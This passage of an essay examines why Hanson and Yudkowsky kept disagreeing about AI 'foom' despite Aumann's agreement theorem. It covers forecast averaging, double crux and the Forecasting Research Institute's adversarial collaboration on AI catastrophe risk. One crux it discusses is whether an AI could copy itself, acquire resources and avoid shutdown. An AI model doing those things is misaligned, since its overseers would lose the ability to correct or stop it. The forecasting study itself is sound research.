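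This follows from Aumann's proof, in which the two people's probabilities have the same average over S, the set of states that their common knowledge leaves open. If Yudkowsky's probability is at least as high as Hanson's in every state in S, it can't be higher in any state with positive probability. Hardly anyone who followed the debate could have doubted which man thought foom more likely, so the lack of exact numbers doesn't explain the disagreement.

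The possibility that Hanson and Yudkowsky were answering different questions is harder to dismiss. In December 2008 Hanson was arguing against a foom that took about a week, while Yudkowsky was defending one that might take two years and need much less growth. Someone could consistently give the first event a 1% chance and the second a 10% chance.

Part of the disagreement may have come from what each man meant by "foom". But at Jane Street in 2011 they agreed to debate a single motion and still took opposite sides. Hanson also objected to the idea of one project outgrowing everyone else, which was part of Yudkowsky's claim at either speed.

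### Limits of computation

Much of the debate was about what to infer from facts that both men already knew. For example, both knew that chimpanzees have smaller brains than humans and no civilisation. Working out what this implies about the returns on improving an AI is like doing a difficult calculation, and they could easily have made different errors in it.

Errors of this kind explain how a disagreement starts better than why it continues. Someone who knows that a calculation is difficult should want a second opinion. Cowen and Hanson observe that people's estimates depend on their mental context, including their style of analysis and what they happen to have been thinking about. If you can't tell which context is most reliable, you should average the estimates from as many as you can. Another person's opinion gives you an estimate from a different context, and including it in the average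 doesn't take much computing power.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also had plenty of time to think, and they returned to the subject repeatedly between 2008 and 2025. In that period Yudkowsky decided that his early views had been too close to Hanson's. If they had disagreed only for lack of time, we would expect the extra years to have brought them somewhat closer.

### Motives

One reader of *The Mechanics of Disagreement* asked whether either man could concede a point without losing status, and another replied that they couldn't. Both men did have something to lose. Yudkowsky's institute depended on people taking the danger seriously, and Hanson was known for using economics to defend unpopular conclusions. A much later commenter suggested that Hanson might have seen the purpose of debating as being an interesting contrarian. If so, their failure to agree would be weak evidence that the question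 was hard to settle.

*Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* makes a more general argument for explanations of this kind. People have conflicting interests, but there is only one reality, so correct reasoning about it shouldn't involve conflict. This helps explain why a persistent dispute about facts can look suspicious. But two people with the same interests can still make different mistakes.

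Both men made concessions in public, which is some evidence against this explanation. Hanson did so over AlphaGo Zero, and Yudkowsky did so in 2021 when he looked back on the debate. But neither gave way on the main question, where we would expect reputation to matter most. The difficulty with motives is that they can explain almost any refusal to change one's mind, including a justified one.

### Is there a respectful way to disagree?

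Even if we knew which condition had failed, we would still have to ask whether its failure excused the disagreement. Finney, Hanson and a third person argued about this in the comments on *The Mechanics of Disagreement*.

Finney began with the three excuses Yudkowsky had listed for continuing to disagree. Two of them, that the other person's arguments are clearly flawed and that they clearly trust themselves too much, amount to calling that person irrational. Finney rejected the third excuse entirely, that they clearly haven't taken your arguments into account. If a rational person hears that you disagree and still doesn't change their mind, they probably have a good reason that you haven't seen, even if they never had time to study your arguments, so their refusal is evidence that should start to change your mind.

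Finney concluded that "there is no respectful way to agree to disagree," because anyone who does so must be prepared to say that the other person is irrational, lying or not seeking the truth.

One reader asked whether you could think someone too unreliable to follow on one issue and still respect them as a whole. The reader added that if you regard disagreement as disrespectful and disrespect as bad, you will be biased towards agreeing. Both are good points. Yudkowsky illustrates the first, since he disagreed with Aumann about religion but went on using his mathematics.

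About a year later another commenter, apparently Wei Dai, challenged Finney's conclusion. The commenter quoted Hanson's result that Bayesian wannabes can disagree because of differences in priors or in computation, and was willing to suppose that both kinds of difference are irrational. But the commenter argued that evolution probably gave people random differences of both kinds, and that nobody seems to know how to resolve them, even in principle. Many disagreements may therefore be both honest and reasonable, and neither person has to call the other irrational or a liar. The commenter thought a debate should try to find the exact differences that caused the disagreement. People could then look for existing ways to resolve those differences or invent new ways.

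Hanson answered that his paper argued against disagreements based on computation. You can always resolve such a disagreement by moving your opinion towards the other person's. If failing to move reduces your average accuracy, he felt he could call it irrational.

The commenter then asked how far you should move and why moving would improve average accuracy. They also asked what the average was taken over, with what probabilities, and who was calculating it. Someone else suggested basing the distance on your own confidence and your estimate of your opponent's. This doesn't help much if you distrust your opponent's confidence.

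Hanson's answer has a serious problem, because moving toward the other person's view might improve accuracy on average across all disputes between educated people and still reduce it when one of them is an expert. Hanson can reply that most people who think they are the expert are wrong. That is a good reason to be cautious, but it depends on a track record, and there isn't one for forecasts about superintelligence.

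### What the debate could test

Aumann's theorem applies only to people who meet its conditions. Hanson and Yudkowsky didn't meet all of them, so their debate is no evidence that the theorem is false.

The debate does contradict the claim that people follow the agreement norm, a claim we already had good reason to doubt. Cowen and Hanson cite laboratory experiments in which people consistently predicted the direction of others' opinions relative to their own, which shouldn't be possible if everyone is using each other's opinions efficiently. The debate also shows that two people can know the theory, endorse it, respect each other and argue for months, and still not agree.

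A single case like this can refute the claim that these advantages always lead to agreement, but it can't show how often they do. It also has no control, because we can't find out how far apart the same two men would have been if they had never heard of Aumann. The norm may have narrowed the gap or had no effect. There is also a selection effect. People wrote books and reviews about this debate because it was long and public, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom's agreement about the $20 in the taxi took a few minutes and got a few lines in a blog post.

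Someone deciding whether to follow the norm mainly needs to know whether it would make them more accurate. The simplest version to examine is averaging the two people's estimates, although the theorem doesn't imply that they should settle on the midpoint.

Suppose Ann and Ben are forecasters who look back at 100 questions on which Ann said 10% and Ben said 70%. If they had averaged their forecasts, both would have said 40%. We can score a forecast by its squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

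| Events that happened | Ann's average error at 10% | Ben's average error at 70% | Average error at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 40 of 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

If 40 of the events happened, averaging would have reduced both Ann's and Ben's errors. If 10 happened, it would have doubled Ann's error, and if 70 happened, it would have increased Ben's.

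The general rule is simple. If events of this kind happen with frequency r, a forecast of q has an average squared error of

r(1 − r) + (q − r)².

The first part is the same for everyone, so the forecast closest to r does best. Ann gains from moving to 40% if r is above 25%, the halfway point between her forecast and the average. Ben gains if r is below 55%, so both gain only if r is between 25% and 55%.

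By this formula, if Ann is convinced that r is 10%, she expects a move to 40% to increase her error by 0.3², or 0.09. Any move looks less accurate to her when she judges it by her present opinion, so Hanson's test can favor moving only if she judges from another standpoint, such as the past record of people in her position.

Averaging can help even if the other person is somewhat worse than you. Suppose Ann and Ben are estimating quantities such as the ages of cars. Neither is too high or too low on average, and Ben's typical error is k times Ann's. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the average of their two estimates has a mean squared error of (1 + k² + 2ρk)/4 times Ann's. She gains if this is less than one, which means

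k² + 2ρk < 3.

If their errors are unrelated, Ann gains as long as Ben's typical error is less than about 1.7 times hers. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.3. With perfect correlation, she gains only if Ben's typical error is smaller than hers. So to benefit from averaging, Hanson and Yudkowsky each had to think that the other wasn't much worse and didn't make the same mistakes, but they didn't have to regard each other as equals.

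We can't apply this test to the main question, because foom hasn't happened and may still happen. Even when we know the answer, we won't be able to judge from a single event whether 1% or 10% was the better forecast.

The debate's smaller predictions are weak evidence that averaging would have helped both men. With two closely related predictions counted as one, the clear verdicts in the 2023 review split two to two. If each man had been 80% sure of his own side on all four, his average squared error would have been 0.34, compared with 0.25 if both had moved to 50%. The evidence is weak because there are only four predictions, and a reviewer selected and worded them afterwards.

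Yudkowsky expected simple methods to generalise more widely than Hanson did, and by his own account they generalised more widely still. Averaging their views on that question would therefore have made Yudkowsky less accurate. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that both people share, and neither man seems to have expected simple networks trained on enormous amounts of text to get as far as they did.

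### Trading evidence and looking for cruxes

Several people have suggested that disputants exchange something more useful than their final opinions. In February 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed on *Overcoming Bias* that people share likelihood ratios instead of posteriors. If you tell me that your evidence favours a claim by 4:1, I can multiply my odds by four without working out your prior.

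Multiplying two people's likelihood ratios works well when their evidence is independent. If both have read the same report and each assigns it a ratio of 3:1, multiplying gives 9:1 and counts the report twice. Most of the evidence in the foom debate was public, so Hanson and Yudkowsky had few independent ratios to multiply. They could still have stated a ratio for each major piece of evidence, such as human evolution or Engelbart's failure, which would have shown where most of their disagreement came from.

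LessWrong's *Disagreement* reports that the site's users have become less interested in Aumann agreement, perhaps because people have too much background information to exchange. Many now prefer *double crux*, a method that Duncan Sabien described there in January 2017. Two people look for a smaller question they disagree on, whose answer would change both their minds about the larger one, and then argue about the smaller question.

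In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky traced much of their dispute to whether better minds come mainly from architecture or from content, but they had no quick way to settle that question.

Probability theory also makes good cruxes hard to find. Rational people can't expect their opinions to move in a particular direction, so someone who gives foom a 1% chance must think there is at most a one in ten chance of learning something that would raise that estimate to 10%. A confident sceptic may therefore be able to name evidence that would change their mind, but must think it unlikely that they will see it.

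### A more structured attempt

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which it defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

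Eleven of the participants were sceptics. Nine of these were *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were worried about AI, and the organisers found them largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe a process far more systematic than the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting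 questions, and participants estimated how each answer would change their forecast of catastrophe.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Neither group moved substantially towards the other. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began. All 22 people took part in the discussions, so there was no comparison group to show how much their opinions would have changed without the discussions.

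One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The conditional forecasts help explain why the expected change was so small. The median sceptic saw a 1% chance that METR would find such abilities. If it did, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. The worried participants' median would be 25% if METR found these abilities and about 23% if it didn't. The two groups would therefore still be about 24 percentage points apart even if METR found the abilities.

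Participants sometimes disagreed about whether the same evidence made catastrophe more or less likely. Ten of them thought catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, eight thought it would be less likely, and four thought such growth would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that more dangerous AI was coming. People who disagree like this can't resolve their disagreement just by sharing evidence, because they first have to agree on what it is evidence for.

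The study helps narrow down what went wrong between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Its participants gave probabilities for a single, carefully defined event, so missing numbers and different questions can't explain most of the disagreement among them. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Participants were also anonymous in the report, so they had less public reputation to protect than two well-known bloggers did. The participants still disagreed by a much larger factor than Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky did in 2008.

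The remaining disagreement was much like the old debate. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and were more willing to rely on arguments with many steps. This supports the explanation based on different starting points. It also fits the explanation that each side doubted the other's reasoning, because people who disagree about what counts as a good argument will naturally distrust each other's conclusions. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, likewise found that people differed mainly in their forecasts and ideas of cause and effect, and less in their moral values.

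The two groups agreed more about the distant future. For a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the median sceptic gave a probability of 30% and the median worried participant 40%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

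The study also found that people were willing to defer, but mostly to their own side. If respected alignment researchers changed their minds about the risk, the median forecast among worried participants would fall to 6%. If superforecasters changed theirs, the median among sceptics would rise to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that when someone people trust changes their mind, they assume surprising new information caused it. The agreement norm is supposed to work this way, but participants gave much less weight to the opinions of the people they were actually talking to.

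Adversarial collaboration may work better when people can run experiments together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had taken part in such projects. About 34% described some change in their beliefs, 24% described no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The researchers rarely abandoned their original theories, but some learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Hanson and Yudkowsky had no experiment that could show them this about their own theories.

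A track record could provide some of the missing evidence about who reasons better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined an earlier project with 169 participants, in which experts and superforecasters also disagreed about the risk from AI. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, so neither could use those results to justify ignoring the other. Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration will have answers by 2030, but the institute says it is still unclear how much a good record over a few years should count in a forecast for 2100.
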